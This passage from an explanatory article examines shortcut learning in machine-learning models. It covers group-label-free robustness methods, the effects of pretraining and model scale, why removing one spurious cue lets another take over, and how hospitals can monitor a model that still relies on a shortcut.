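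Newer work hasn't removed the dependence on group labels. *SAGE* (2026) reports that JTT's accuracy on CelebA's worst group is 40.6% without any group labels, even for validation. That is lower than the 44.6% from ordinary training and half the 81.1% JTT reaches with group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison, including those designed to work without group labels, used group information to select the final model.

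A method called DISC does better without group labels, reaching 88.7% on Waterbirds in the *SAGE* comparison, against 92.9% for last-layer retraining. But Ye and colleagues explain that DISC searches among predefined concepts, so someone still has to include the right one.

### Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, can help reduce reliance on shortcuts. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group where the model does worst, consistently improved as the pretraining data grew larger and more diverse. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a small network trained from scratch to tell dogs from cats relied on a planted shortcut, while a pretrained copy relied more on the animals. However, the pretraining data already included dogs and cats, so a hospital can't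 assume the same benefit for a rare disease.

Making the model bigger helps less. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ordinary photographs and 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are false cues, the correlation was only 0.05. The correlation with the amount of training data was higher, at 0.41.

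Data quality also seemed to matter. On UrbanCars, models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the averages cover different models, so part of the gap may have other causes. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger chatbots.

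*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images, using 124 kinds of spurious pattern. Even the leading models of the time often relied on these patterns. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns not included in that training, but it lowered the models' overall performance.

### Why another cue takes over

Once a cue lets a model predict nearly every training example correctly, learning other features barely lowers the loss. Removing the cue raises the loss again, and training then favors the next feature that lowers it, whether or not that feature is relevant. The password-attack detectors switched from the time-to-live value to the window size in this way. Cylance risked the same result when it removed the most easily manipulated features from its antivirus program.

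Balancing every possible cue at once soon becomes impossible. With two possible answers, one yes-or-no cue makes four groups and ten make 2,048, which is more than the number of scans in the two-hospital example. If a cue matches the answer perfectly, some groups are empty and no weighting can fill them. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% when the background matched the bird in 95% of training pictures and 46.4% when it always matched.

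### Using a model that still has a shortcut

A hospital or company that uses a model despite a known shortcut can track how often the cue appears and how accurate the model is on cases with and without the cue. Tracking the cue's frequency gives an early warning because it doesn't require waiting for diagnoses. If hospital A changes its tag, staff can stop using the model's scores and go back to reading scans in their usual order until someone has retested the model.

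Monitoring also has to cover changes in the task. When Beltiukov and colleagues attacked their server with a different password-guessing tool, the detectors' average F1 fell to 0.84. Retraining on attacks from both tools raised it to 0.93. They knew about the drop because they had launched the attacks themselves. For attacks with a new goal, they propose combining several models with human analysis.

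Human review is least useful when the model decides which cases people see. Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a radiologist only if the model's predicted risk is between 10% and 90%, meaning it is unsure. The tag-reading model gives every scan from A a 40% risk and every scan from B a 2% risk. The radiologist would read all 1,000 scans from A and none from B, and would miss all 20 of B's sick patients. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models, where spurious associations cause confident, consistent errors that standard detectors miss and larger models still make.

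Reviewing some cases at random avoids this blind spot, but it is slow. A radiologist who reads 50 random scans from B has about a 64% chance of finding at least one sick patient, and a single miss by the model wouldn't reveal a shortcut. If the hospital already suspects the tag, it can learn more from 50 readings by choosing patients from B whose symptoms suggest pneumonia but whom the model called clear.
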